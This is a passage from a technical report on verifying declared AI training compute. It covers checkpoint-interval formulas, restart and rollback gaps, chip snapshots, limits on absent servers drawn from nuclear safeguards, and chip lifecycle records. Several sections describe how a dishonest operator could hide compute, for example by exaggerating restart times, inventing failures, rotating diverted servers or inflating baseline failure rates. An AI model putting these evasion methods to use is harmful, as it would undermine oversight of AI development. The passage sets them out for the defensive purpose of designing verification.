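
Salpekar and colleagues designed their gradient exchange for messages of 200 to 500 megabytes. If a non-compliant GPU sent one such message per step, it would add 0.9 to 2.2 terabytes of unexplained data a day.

If an operator admits non-compliant chips, it should put them in separate replicas. GPUs within a replica exchange data constantly, so one unverified chip could affect everything the replica produces. With separate replicas, unverified data enters the compliant part of the cluster only through gradient exchanges between replicas, which are easier to record. Separation does not protect the model weights, however. A returning replica copies the whole model before it contributes anything, so once a non-compliant replica has joined, the operator can take the weights and continue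 training them elsewhere.

Older chips could also be fitted with a separate monitoring device. Baker and colleagues think network taps could be retrofitted to existing accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne consider a modified network card the most promising component for outside developers to build. The device would sign the join record for the chip behind it. Its signature would prove the identity of the network card but not of the GPU, which the operator could swap unless the card and the GPU were sealed in the same enclosure.

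The join record should therefore specify whether the evidence comes from the chip, an attached device or neither, and the epoch statement should count the members in each class. A single status based on the weakest member, as in Kostal and colleagues' draft, would give a cluster with one old chip the same result as a cluster of only old chips. The verifier should also determine each chip's class from an ownership directory like Shavit's rather than from the operator's declaration, because an operator could avoid attestation by declaring a modern chip as an old one.

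## Work lost between checkpoints, and the gaps it leaves in the record

Membership records show which devices belong to a cluster, but not what they were doing at any given time. In an ordinary synchronous job, one failure stops the whole job. The operator restarts it from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), and the GPUs repeat the work they had done since. Neither the restart nor the lost work leaves a trace in the finished model, so a verifier has to account for both in some other way. The time lost depends partly on how often the operator saves checkpoints.

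### How often to save

Frequent saves slow training down, while infrequent ones mean that each failure destroys more work. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), found a simple formula for the best compromise. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a shorter derivation in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. Let *τ* be the training time between saves, *δ* the delay that each save causes and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving takes up about *δ*/*τ* of the job's time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys *τ*/2 of work on average, once in every period *M*. The share of time lost is

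*L(τ)* = *δ*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*M*).

The loss is smallest where the derivative, −*δ*/*τ*² + 1/(2*M*), equals zero. This gives Young's formula:

*τ* = √(2*δM*).

At this interval, saving and repeated work cost the same amount, and together they take √(2*δ*/*M*) of the job's time.

Young's example was an IBM mainframe that ran for 14.72 hours between failures and needed 15 seconds to save, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes. For a cluster with a 30-second save and a failure every three hours, the best interval is 13.4 minutes, with a loss of 7.5%. With a 10-second save and a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval is just under 2.5 minutes, with a loss of 13.6%. Only the delay to training counts as save time. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that a full save on a large system runs in the background for several minutes but typically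 holds up the job for only seconds.

Young's approximation becomes less accurate when failures are very frequent. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for several failures between saves and for failures during a restart. If *δ* is less than 2*M*, his formula is

*τ* = √(2*δM*) × [1 + ⅓√(*δ*/2*M*) + ⅑(*δ*/2*M*)] − *δ*.

For the two clusters above, this changes the interval only slightly, to 13.1 minutes and 2.3 minutes. The formula leaves out restart time because it adds to the time lost in each failure without changing the best interval between saves.

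Both formulas assume that failures are random and independent. Young knew that failures cluster in practice when people wrongly think they have fixed a fault. Meta's lemon nodes are a modern example.

Many operators save less often than the formulas suggest. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes as the typical interval. Meta's FT-HSDP system writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. With one failure every 18 minutes on average, a synchronous job would have only a 16% chance of running that long without a failure. FT-HSDP can save this rarely because a returning replica copies its state from a healthy one, so the stored checkpoint is needed only when the whole system restarts.

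### Recovery at 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues found that a synchronous restart takes up to 10 minutes at this scale. Opening the network connections takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. The first training step can then take several minutes, partly because the software has to compile code and load data. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Including repeated work and a 10-second save every two and a half minutes would reduce this to about 35%.

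With FT-HSDP, the whole cluster stalls for about 3 minutes per failure. For the other 7 minutes of the repair, 11 of the 12 replicas keep training. Effective training time rises to (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%. (The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.)

The 3-minute figure is partly a projection. In the test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Meta's engineers traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a power-smoothing feature and a software bug. They had found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test. At the measured stall times, effective training time would be about 72%.

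Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. It estimates that Llama 3's largest run lost about 2.1% of its time to saving checkpoints and repeating work, assuming a 2.5-second save every four minutes. For the same model, failures would overwhelm training only at about 70 million GPUs, when the time between failures would be as short as the time needed to save a checkpoint. Keeping checkpoints in other GPUs' memory would raise the limit to about 560 million.

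These limits don't include the time a job takes to restart. At Epoch AI's rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 300,000 GPUs would have a failure every 10 minutes, and a job that took 10 minutes to restart would make little progress. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on much faster recovery. This seems achievable, since Zhao and colleagues reduced recovery from about 1,000 seconds to 29, although only on 128 GPUs. If Epoch AI is right, clusters will keep growing and verifiers will have more failures to account for.

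### The restart gap and the rollback gap

The restart gap is the time during a restart when GPUs have power but are not training the declared job. The rollback gap is the time between the last save and the failure, when the GPUs were computing but no checkpoint reflects the result. A prover could use the rollback gap for something else and label it as lost work. The verifier would have a checkpoint, a reported failure and a restart from the same checkpoint, but no evidence of what the GPUs did in between.

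The table estimates both gaps for a 90-day run. It assumes that operators save at Young's interval, with 30-second saves on the smaller cluster and 10-second saves on the larger one. It also assumes a 10-minute restart for the smaller cluster.

| Cluster and recovery method | Failures in 90 days | Restart gap (GPU-days) | Rollback gap (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 GPUs, failure every 3 hours, synchronous | 720 | 82,000 | 55,000 |
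| 98,304 GPUs, failure every 51 minutes, synchronous | 2,520 | 1.7 million | 356,000 |
| 98,304 GPUs, failure every 18 minutes, synchronous | 7,200 | 4.9 million | 602,000 |
| 98,304 GPUs, failure every 18 minutes, FT-HSDP | 7,200 | 1.8 million | At most one 20-second step per failure |

By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3 took 3,640 H100-days, and training his projected trillion-parameter model would take 1.47 million. An honest cluster needs most of its restart time to get running again, so the table shows how much time is unexplained, not how much a prover could use. The rollback gap is smaller, but the GPUs are fully operational throughout it. Saving a checkpoint every 30 minutes instead of every 13 would increase the smaller cluster's rollback gap from 55,000 to 123,000 GPU-days.

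The rollback figures also depend on failures happening at random times. A prover who invents failures could time each one just before a save, which would double the gap. Daly's model could help detect this. With a 10-second save and a failure every 18 minutes, genuine failures should occur on average 49% of the way from one save to the next. Over 7,200 failures, chance would shift this average by only about a third of a percentage point. An average of 55% would justify an inquiry, but it wouldn't prove that failures were invented, because real failures may be more common at certain points in the cycle.

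### Hashing successive checkpoints

An operator can commit to its checkpoints by sending their hashes to the verifier's log as it creates them. For checkpoint *k*, the entry could be

*c(k)* = *H*(*c(k − 1)*, *H(W(k))*, *n(k)*, *H(D(k))*),

where *W(k)* is the saved state, *n(k)* is the training step and *D(k)* is the data used since the previous checkpoint. The entries form a chain in the same way as epoch statements, so the operator can't replace a checkpoint later. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying that someone really carried out a claimed training run, uses a similar commitment, with one Merkle root for each group of checkpoints.

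If the log-keeper records when each entry arrives, the verifier can also use the chain to measure the gaps. In the 18-minute example, checkpoints normally arrive 157 seconds apart. If a failure occurs 74 seconds into an interval and the restart takes 10 minutes, the next checkpoint arrives after 831 seconds. The verifier can see that this interval is 674 seconds longer than normal, but not what happened during the extra time.

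Hashing the state after every training step, without saving it, would reveal more. If training is deterministic, a job restarted after a genuine failure repeats the lost steps on the same data and should reach the same hashes. If the hashes match, the cluster has computed those steps at least once. It may not have computed them twice, because an operator who had secretly kept the supposedly lost state could submit the same hashes again while the GPUs did other work. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence of what was in the GPUs' memory at the time.

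### Snapshots taken by the chip

Shavit proposes firmware that interrupts a chip at random moments and copies the model weights in its memory to the prover's storage. The firmware either keeps a hash of the copy on the chip or sends a signed hash to a server the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash, the chip can't resume until the server acknowledges receipt. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each snapshot. The prover must later produce weights that match the hash, along with a transcript of the training that led to them.

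The snapshots cover both gaps because they don't depend on the job's schedule. Shavit's example rate is 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, so the expected number is one tenth of the GPU-days used, whether those days are continuous or split into thousands of short periods. A hidden repeat of GPT-3's training would produce about 364 snapshots. If the verifier examined 1% of all snapshots, it would have a 97% chance of finding at least one from the hidden run.

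In a large synchronous job across 98,304 GPUs, some GPU would pause about every nine seconds, or more than twice per training step, and the others might have to wait for it. If each pause lasted one second, the cluster could lose up to 11% of its time.

The firmware also has to find where a program stores its weights, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. A snapshot taken during a genuine restart might contain a partly loaded checkpoint that matches no entry in the log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years.

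### Re-running part of the training

A verifier can test a training transcript by repeating a small part of it. Shavit adapts a method called proof-of-learning, in which the verifier starts from saved weights *W(i)*, trains for *k* steps on the recorded data and compares its result, *W′(i + k)*, with the prover's:

‖*W(i + k)* − *W′(i + k)*‖ < *ε*.

The tolerance *ε* allows for small numerical differences between honest runs. To keep the model and data confidential, the re-run would take place on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

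In the synchronous example with a failure every 18 minutes, a 90-day run would have about 18,000 intervals with a saved checkpoint at each end. If 1% of them were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false interval. Re-running 300 intervals would take about 50,000 GPU-days, or 50 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s.

Sampling is much weaker against a single false join, where a prover presents segments from different training runs as consecutive parts of one run. Baker and colleagues warn of this attack and recommend testing every segment with checks that need little compute, as a better defence. Every restart is a natural place for a false join, so the verifier should at least check that the job resumed from the last checkpoint in the chain.

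The size of *ε* depends on how repeatable training is. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and fast GPU programs don't always keep the same order. *OVIG* (2026), which presents a system for checking outsourced training, describes exact replay as difficult in optimised training and sets its tolerance from measurements instead. A tolerance makes re-running practical, but it can also let a forged transcript pass, and researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks. A tolerance would also rule out the step hashes described above, because two slightly different states have completely different hashes.

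Exact repetition is possible in narrower settings. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) achieves it on NVIDIA hardware without slowing the model down, provided that the software avoids floating-point atomic operations (which can add numbers in a varying order) and the operator records details such as the GPU model and the exact weights. But this result applies to running a finished model, not to training one. Meta's deterministic training test runs on a single server and requires engineers to switch off several optimisations. With FT-HSDP, the replicas that contribute gradients also change after each failure, so an exact re-run would need the list of replicas in every step.

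Re-running also can't directly check what happened in either gap, because the rollback gap has no saved checkpoint at its end and the restart gap contains no declared training to repeat.

### Attesting on a separate clock

If GPUs attest only when they join a job, the operator's software controls when the verifier can observe them. The unpredictable daily challenges suggested for attestation epochs avoid this, and about 680 of them would fall within each 10-minute restart of the whole cluster. GPUs that were rebooting couldn't answer, but those waiting for the job to resume could. If the verifier also requested the CPU's evidence, it would learn which virtual machine was using the GPU. A hidden job would then have to run inside an approved virtual machine, which restricts the job only if that machine can't load arbitrary programs.

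The length of the attestation interval matters too. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from two companies and the US research organisation MITRE, requires the interval to be configurable and the system to disclose it, but doesn't prescribe a length. It recommends marking a machine as failed once it has been silent for twice the interval, and letting the verifier request an extra check at any time. A reboot or crash recovery starts a new session, and the machine has to attest fully again before anyone relies on it.

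In a training cluster, the twice-the-interval rule has the same weakness as the heartbeat thresholds in swarm attestation. With a five-minute interval, one slightly slow synchronous restart could cause all 98,304 GPUs to be marked as failed, while with a daily interval a GPU could be silent for nearly two days before anyone noticed. The draft's rule on reboots is more useful to a verifier because each new session gives the times of the last report before a restart and the first one after it, which limit how long the GPU could have been doing something else. Self-measurement could narrow that period further, and a trustworthy count of the operations each chip performs would cover both gaps.

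### Are the gaps too short to use?

A prover who uses only genuine failures and ordinary software seems unlikely to be able to train a large model in such short gaps. A hidden job would have to start up too, and at this scale the declared job needs up to 10 minutes to do so. If the hidden job took just as long, it would run out of time before its first step. The prover also can't predict when failures will happen, and the hidden job would have to save its own state before each gap ended.

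A prover that can restart faster than it admits could run a hidden job in the unreported time. Suppose a synchronous restart takes three minutes but the prover reports ten. Over 7,200 failures, the seven-minute difference adds up to 3.4 million GPU-days. Even if the hidden job spent five of every seven minutes loading and saving, about 980,000 GPU-days would remain, or two-thirds of what Shavit's trillion-parameter model would need. The prover could also invent failures to create longer gaps when it wants them.

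Some useful work doesn't need a large, tightly connected cluster. Epoch AI points out that idle spare servers can run low-priority jobs that stop whenever the main job needs the machines. Generating training data with an existing model divides easily into small tasks like these, as do many small experiments. Large-scale training is also getting better at handling interruptions. In Meta's tests on 256 GPUs, repeatedly removing and restoring replicas had no significant effect on the final model, so a hidden job built the same way could also cope with interruptions.

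The verifier can make it harder for the operator to exaggerate restart times by timing its recovery software in a supervised test, on the same hardware and at a similar scale. The verifier could then accept restarts up to the measured time and treat anything longer as unexplained absence. The operator would have to repeat the test after each major software update, because a 10-minute allowance would be far too long if the new software recovers in three.

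## Setting how many members may be missing

Even an honest cluster always has some members missing, so a verifier has to decide how many absences to accept. A stricter limit leaves less computing power unobserved but causes more false alarms. Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice when their measurements can't account for all of a plant's plutonium. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to quantify four things: the amount of material that matters, how soon inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detection and the chance of a false alarm. For unirradiated plutonium, the agency's goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within a month, with 90 to 95% confidence and a false alarm rate of 5% (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against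 Diversion?*). There seem to be no agreed equivalents for accelerators, so the limits below are worked examples.

### The limit if failures are independent

In the cluster of 98,304 GPUs in 12,288 servers, 80 failures a day and three-day repairs leave 240 servers absent on average. If failures are independent and their rate is constant, the number absent follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √240, or about 15. Four standard deviations above the average is about 300 servers, or 2.4% of the cluster, so the quorum threshold would be 97.6%.

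An honest cluster would exceed a limit of 300 absent servers about 0.008% of the time. With a new epoch at every change, a 90-day run has about 14,400 epochs, so on average about one would exceed the limit. But a server that is absent in one epoch is usually absent in the next, so the epochs over the limit would be bunched together and most runs would have none. Lowering the limit to 270 servers would reduce the number of unobserved GPUs by 240, but an honest cluster would then exceed it 2.6% of the time.

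### Faults that remove many servers at once

Real failures are often linked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that failures can affect a single device, a server, a rack or the whole fleet. In the Meta network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, one switch connects the GPUs in a rack, and other switches connect all the racks in a zone. A switch fault can therefore cut off many healthy servers.

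Rack-scale systems share even more equipment. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 as a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips. Every GPU has a link to every switch chip, so one failed switch chip affects all 72 GPUs. Failed switches caused most of the NVLink faults in the Beam report.

Some of these faults are rare. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.051% of its rack switches have a critical error or crash each month, or about one failure every two months among 1,000 switches. Alibaba also connects each server to two switches, so losing one doesn't isolate the server. In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, only two of the 678 interruptions came from system cooling, though the count doesn't show how many servers each one affected. Firmware bugs, by contrast, raise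 the failure rate of every server with the same part, possibly for weeks. One such bug put some of Meta's solid-state drives into read-only mode.

Suppose servers leave and return in groups of *b*. On average 240/*b* groups are absent, and the standard deviation of the number of absent servers is

*b* × √(240/*b*) = √(240*b*).

For whole 72-GPU racks, *b* is 9 and the standard deviation is 46. The table compares this case with a cluster that loses 128 servers for three days at a time, once every 16 days on average, and whose failures are otherwise independent. The size and frequency of these outages are invented. The average number absent is 240 in every row.

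| Pattern of absences | Standard deviation | Limit at four standard deviations | Time above 300 absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single servers, independent | 15 | 300 (2.4%) | 0.008% |
| Whole 72-GPU racks (counted as nine servers each) | 46 | 426 (3.5%) | 10% |
| Single servers plus 128-server outages | 57 | 469 (3.8%) | 17% |

Counting standard deviations is also unreliable when large outages are possible. In the last row, two outages sometimes overlap, and the number absent exceeds 469 about 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.003% under a normal distribution.

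A verifier could raise the limit to allow for large outages, but it would then tolerate the same number of absences when there was no outage. It is better to handle large outages separately, with one explanation for each failed switch or cooling unit and evidence of which servers depended on it. That evidence should be strong, because a prover that faked a rack failure would gain 72 tightly connected GPUs, which are more useful for a hidden job than 72 scattered around the building.

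### How much the missing GPUs could compute

The amount of computation that *n* GPUs can do in time *t* is

*C* = *n* × *p* × *u* × *t*,

where *p* is a GPU's peak speed and *u* is the share of the peak that it achieves. An H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 2,000 H100s (slightly more than the average number absent) perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. They reach 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in about 146 days.

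| GPUs in use | Share of peak speed | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 40% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 609 |
| 2,000 | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 117 |
| 2,400 | 40% | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | 122 |
| 20,000 | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 15 |

These figures assume that the missing GPUs run the hidden job without interruption and can communicate well enough to train one model. They also assume 16-bit arithmetic, though an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 40% as an example of average utilisation in training, while Baker and colleagues say about 50% is already common.

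The first row is the gap between the average of 240 absent servers and the limit of 300. If the verifier knew that the 240 were broken, a prover could hide only the other 60, which hold 480 GPUs. But a prover could repair a server in three hours and report that it took three days. Without evidence about individual servers, the verifier has to assume that all 2,400 GPUs in the 300 servers allowed to be absent could be working.

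The last row is for a prover with ten clusters of this size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could pool many small amounts of compute into one large training run. The verifier therefore needs a total for everything the prover owns as well as a limit for each cluster.

### Four rules on the same cluster

The simplest rule sets a fixed share per epoch, so no more than 300 servers may be absent at any time. It detects a sudden, large diversion immediately. But a prover can keep servers diverted for the whole run and stay just below the limit by returning a few whenever genuine failures rise.

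A second option is a cumulative allowance of device-hours. In 90 days, the honest cluster would accumulate 21,600 server-days of absence on average. If repair times follow an exponential distribution, the standard deviation is about 360, so an allowance four standard deviations above the average would be 23,040 server-days, or 4.4 million GPU-hours. This is less than the 27,000 server-days that the fixed share permits, because random variation partly cancels out over a long run. A cumulative allowance also converts directly into a maximum number of operations. However, the prover chooses when to use it, and the verifier may not discover an excess until the run is nearly over.

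Lyman describes a case of slow detection at the Thorp nuclear reprocessing plant in Britain. A pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, and eight months passed before the plant's accounting staff noticed a discrepancy. The company said it had designed its accounts to give overall balances rather than to track material closer to real time.

Another rule limits how long a device can be continuously absent, for example to 14 days. This makes it harder to move GPUs to another site, because they would have to return every two weeks to attest. A prover that diverts GPUs without moving them can get around the limit by rotating which ones are absent. Diverting 240 servers and swapping each one every 13 days takes about 18 swaps a day, which would be hard to notice among 80 genuine failures. A GPU could also attest for one minute and leave again, so the rule should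 require it to stay for some minimum time. With exponential repair times, about 68 honest repairs in a 90-day run would take longer than 14 days, and the verifier would have to check each one.

The fourth rule is a sequential test, which adds up small excesses until they become convincing. A common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Yilmaz (2015), who applied it to the diversion of enriched uranium, explains that it minimises the expected delay in detection while restricting false alarms. If *X(t)* is the average number of servers absent on day *t*, one possible test is

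*S(t)* = max(0, *S(t − 1)* + *X(t)* − 250),

with an alarm when *S(t)* exceeds 450. The test ignores the first ten servers above the expected 240 and adds up the rest. With independent failures and exponential repair times, these settings would give an honest cluster roughly one false alarm in ten years. A prover that kept its excess below ten servers, or 80 GPUs, could probably avoid an alarm for a whole 90-day run.

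Researchers in nuclear material accounting have compared similar rules. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* compares a yearly test of cumulative losses with more frequent tests, including CUSUM. It argues that inspectors who take frequent measurements should test for losses as each result arrives. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* notes that no test can be both the most sensitive and the fastest, so it compares tests on selected patterns of loss. The table makes the same kind of comparison for the cluster and gives the day on which each rule would raise an alarm.

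| What the prover does | Fixed share | Cumulative allowance | Limit per device | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes half the cluster offline on day 1 only | Day 1 | Day 72 | None | Day 1 |
| Keeps 299 servers absent and rotates them | None | Day 78 | None | Day 10 |
| Diverts 20 extra servers and rotates them | Only by chance | Day 89 | None | About day 40 |
| Removes 200 servers for good but repairs the rest faster, keeping the total at 240 | None | None | Day 15 | None |

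A verifier can use all four rules together, since each takes little computation once the membership record exists. Their false alarms add up, however, so each limit has to be slightly looser than it would be if its rule were used alone. The four rules would still miss a prover that repairs its servers faster than it claims, keeps the total at 240 and rotates the diverted servers.

### When the operator sets its own baseline

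All the limits above assume that an honest cluster has 240 servers absent on average. If the verifier takes that figure from the operator's early records, a prover can inflate it from the first day. Suppose repairs really take one day, so that 80 servers are broken at any time, but the prover reports three days and diverts the other 160. The verifier observes 240 absences throughout the run, so CUSUM has no change from the baseline to detect. The diverted servers hold 1,280 GPUs, which would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 228 days.

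A verifier that regularly updates its baseline can also miss a slow rise in absences. If absences rose by 2% a week, they would go from 240 to about 310 in 13 weeks, and no single week would look unusual.

The IAEA's former method for calculating the smallest loss it could expect to detect shows how much an uncertain baseline matters. Lyman gives the formula as

*E* = 3.29 × *δ* × *A*,

where *δ* is the relative uncertainty of the measurements and *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. The 3.29 is twice 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. One half keeps false alarms to 5% and the other gives a 95% chance of detection. For a large Japanese reprocessing plant with 1% uncertainty, the result was 246 kilograms of plutonium a year, about 30 times the IAEA's goal of 8 kilograms.

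For the GPU cluster, random failures alone would give a 90-day average with a standard deviation of about four servers. A verifier with a perfect baseline could therefore detect an excess of about 13 servers. If the baseline had a standard error of 20%, or 48 servers, the smallest detectable excess would be about 158 servers, or nearly 1,300 GPUs. A longer run would reduce this number only slightly, because the baseline error is the same every day.

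An error of 20% may even be optimistic if the baseline comes from other fleets. Published failure rates for large clusters range from 2.3 to 6.5 per 1,000 servers per day, and the causes vary too. *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on network faults in training clusters, reports that Alibaba attributes 15.8% of its training failures to the network, while Azure's figure for InfiniBand clusters is 8.3%. Companies also detect failures differently. Lablup relies mainly on the GPU driver's error codes, whereas ByteDance's system analyses measurements from the whole machine. A verifier should therefore compare clusters with similar chips, cooling and age, and count failures in the same way.

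Other operators could also report their failure rates less honestly once rules depend on them. If every operator benefits from a generous allowance, they all have a reason to report more failures. Figures published before such rules existed are less likely to be inflated, since the companies probably wanted their clusters to look reliable, but these figures become less relevant as hardware changes.

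Repair evidence is harder to inflate. If an operator reports 80 failures a day and says many need new parts, there should be matching orders, deliveries and returned components. The manufacturer also knows how many chips all its customers return, although it may not be independent of the prover. A prover can exaggerate how often servers fail or how long repairs take, and these sources together could give an estimate of each.

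Nuclear inspectors, plant operators and states already share a reference of this kind for measurement errors, a set of benchmark values that Richet describes in *International Target Values*. The current edition is the Joint Research Centre's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). An equivalent for accelerators could list the expected failure rate and repair time for each model, with a range for each figure. An operator that exceeded a range would have to explain why.

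Even a plausible explanation can be expensive to check. Lyman describes a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, where powder stuck to the equipment and the amount of plutonium unaccounted for grew to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The instruments that measured the stuck powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kilograms had gone elsewhere. The operator resisted opening the equipment until the discrepancy became public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and took more than two years to reduce the unexplained amount below 10 kilograms.

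### Whether a small share of a cluster is harmless

Frontier training needs a very large number of tightly connected chips, which is some reason to worry less about a missing 2% of a cluster. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, the whole cluster could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 50 times as many as 2,000 missing GPUs could. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI as thousands of chips working for several months, so the hidden job would be at the bottom of that range. They also suggest that a treaty might cover only much larger clusters, with hundreds of thousands of chips.

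The argument about connections is weaker. A GPU that is absent from the attestation record may still be in its rack with a working network card. In Meta's network, latency is seven times as high between racks in the same zone as within a rack, and 30 times as high between buildings. A prover that relied on genuine failures would get servers scattered across these distances, but it could avoid this by inventing failures in neighbouring racks.

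Slow links don't rule out training either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 experiment that efficiently trained models with a billion parameters over connections of 500 megabits per second. It also predicted in 2024 that training across many sites would work at large scale, with drawbacks that a determined state would accept. The more recent *Agora* design is for training over the internet. The 2023 experiment was small, though, and none of this proves that a frontier model could train well over slow links. Deliberately restricted links could still be a serious obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that limits set just high enough for running text models would hold training to about 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million for Llama, even after a hundredfold allowance for methods such as compression. But the limits work only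 if the verifier controls the cables, which it usually can't do for a server that is supposedly in repair.

Small amounts of compute also become more useful over time. The report cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later, which 2,000 H100s could perform in 49 days. A prover may not need to train a model from scratch. It already has the declared model, and the rules could forbid training that model further or using it heavily. Restricted links would hardly slow synthetic data generation.

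Whether the missing share is harmless therefore depends on the rule. If the rule is meant to stop a rival from secretly training the world's largest model, 2% is probably tolerable. If it is meant to prevent any hidden use of 10²⁵ operations in a year, the number of GPUs that could be secretly working must average less than about 800, or 0.8% of the cluster. At the lower published failure rate, an honest cluster with three-day repairs has about 680 GPUs absent, just under that limit. At the higher rate it has 1,920 absent, and the verifier would need evidence that nearly 60% of the absent GPU time went unused.

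## Keeping records for failed, repaired and retired accelerators

A limit on absences controls how many GPUs may be missing, but not what happens to them. A verifier therefore also needs to keep a record of each accelerator after it leaves the cluster, through test benches, repair shops and storerooms, until it is destroyed. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews proposals for registries that would track each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares them with nuclear material accountancy. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Enforcement should also be easier than for most goods, because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023.

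*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

### From service to destruction

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty that would allow data-centre AI chips only in production facilities, data centres, storage facilities and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Because chips could not be anywhere else, each chip's record should include its location and custodian as well as its condition.

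Suppose a GPU stops responding on 3 March. The log-keeper notes the missed deadline and the operator files a leave record. Technicians find a memory fault that a reset doesn't clear, and the operator ships the GPU to a repairer. The repairer can't fix it, supplies a new replacement and sends the failed GPU to an elimination facility. The table gives a possible record for each step. These records extend the leave and join records used for attestation epochs.

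| Change of state | Who signs | Evidence | Effect on keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service to absent | Log-keeper and operator | Time of last valid report, stated reason | Other members renew their link keys; the verifier suspends the device's permission to join |
| Absent to under test | Operator | Location, error logs, test results | None; the device can still sign reports |
| Under test to in service | Device and verifier | Fresh valid report | The verifier restores permission; the device gets new link keys |
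| Under test to sent for repair | Operator, then repairer on arrival | Chip identity, board serial number, package seal number | Permission stays suspended in every cluster |
| Repair to returned | Repairer, device and verifier | List of new parts, fresh valid report | Same identity key, new link keys |
| Repair to replaced | Repairer, operator and new device | Old and new identities, entered in both records | The new device gets permission; the old one stays suspended |
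| Any state to retired | Operator and verifier | Place in sealed storage | The verifier withdraws permission permanently but keeps the public key |
| Retired to destroyed | Elimination facility and independent witness | Match with the recorded identity, remains of the chip | The manufacturer revokes the device's certificate |

A device should stay in the sender's inventory until the recipient signs for it. Otherwise it could leave one inventory without entering another, and neither party would have to explain where it went.

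A verifier can't remotely erase or replace a chip's built-in identity key, but it controls the permission attached to that key. It should keep the public key even after the chip is supposed to have been destroyed, so it can recognise any later signature from that chip.

### Google regenerates its policy after every hardware change

Large companies already keep some of these records. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, last updated in May 2024, describes an attestation policy, a signed document for each machine. The policy lists the unique hardware identity, expected firmware and position in the machine of every component that has its own root of trust (the hardware that measures and attests to what the component runs).

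When technicians assemble or repair a machine, Google's control software creates a model of the hardware that should be in it. The software combines this model with the programs the machine should run, signs a new policy and stores it on the machine. Each policy has a revocation number, and Google sends lists of revoked numbers to the machines that check attestations. Without revocation, someone could put an old part back, restore the old policy and pass the check. The lists go out separately from the policies, so an old policy could remain usable until the next list arrives.

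A machine that fails attestation gets no customer jobs. Google's repair system first tries to reinstall the machine's software automatically. Google finds that most failures come from bugs in software updates, and it automatically stops an update when failures rise. A verifier should therefore expect many healthy accelerators to fail attestation after a bad update, and record invalid reports separately from missing ones.

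Under Google's system, when technicians replace a part, the new policy shows what the machine should now contain but doesn't have to show where the old part went, which a verifier would need to know. Google also writes and signs its own policies, which makes sense when it is protecting its customers' workloads. A verifier that suspected the operator would require a hash of each new policy in its own log, along with a leave record for every part listed in the old policy but not the new one.

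### Identity after a repair

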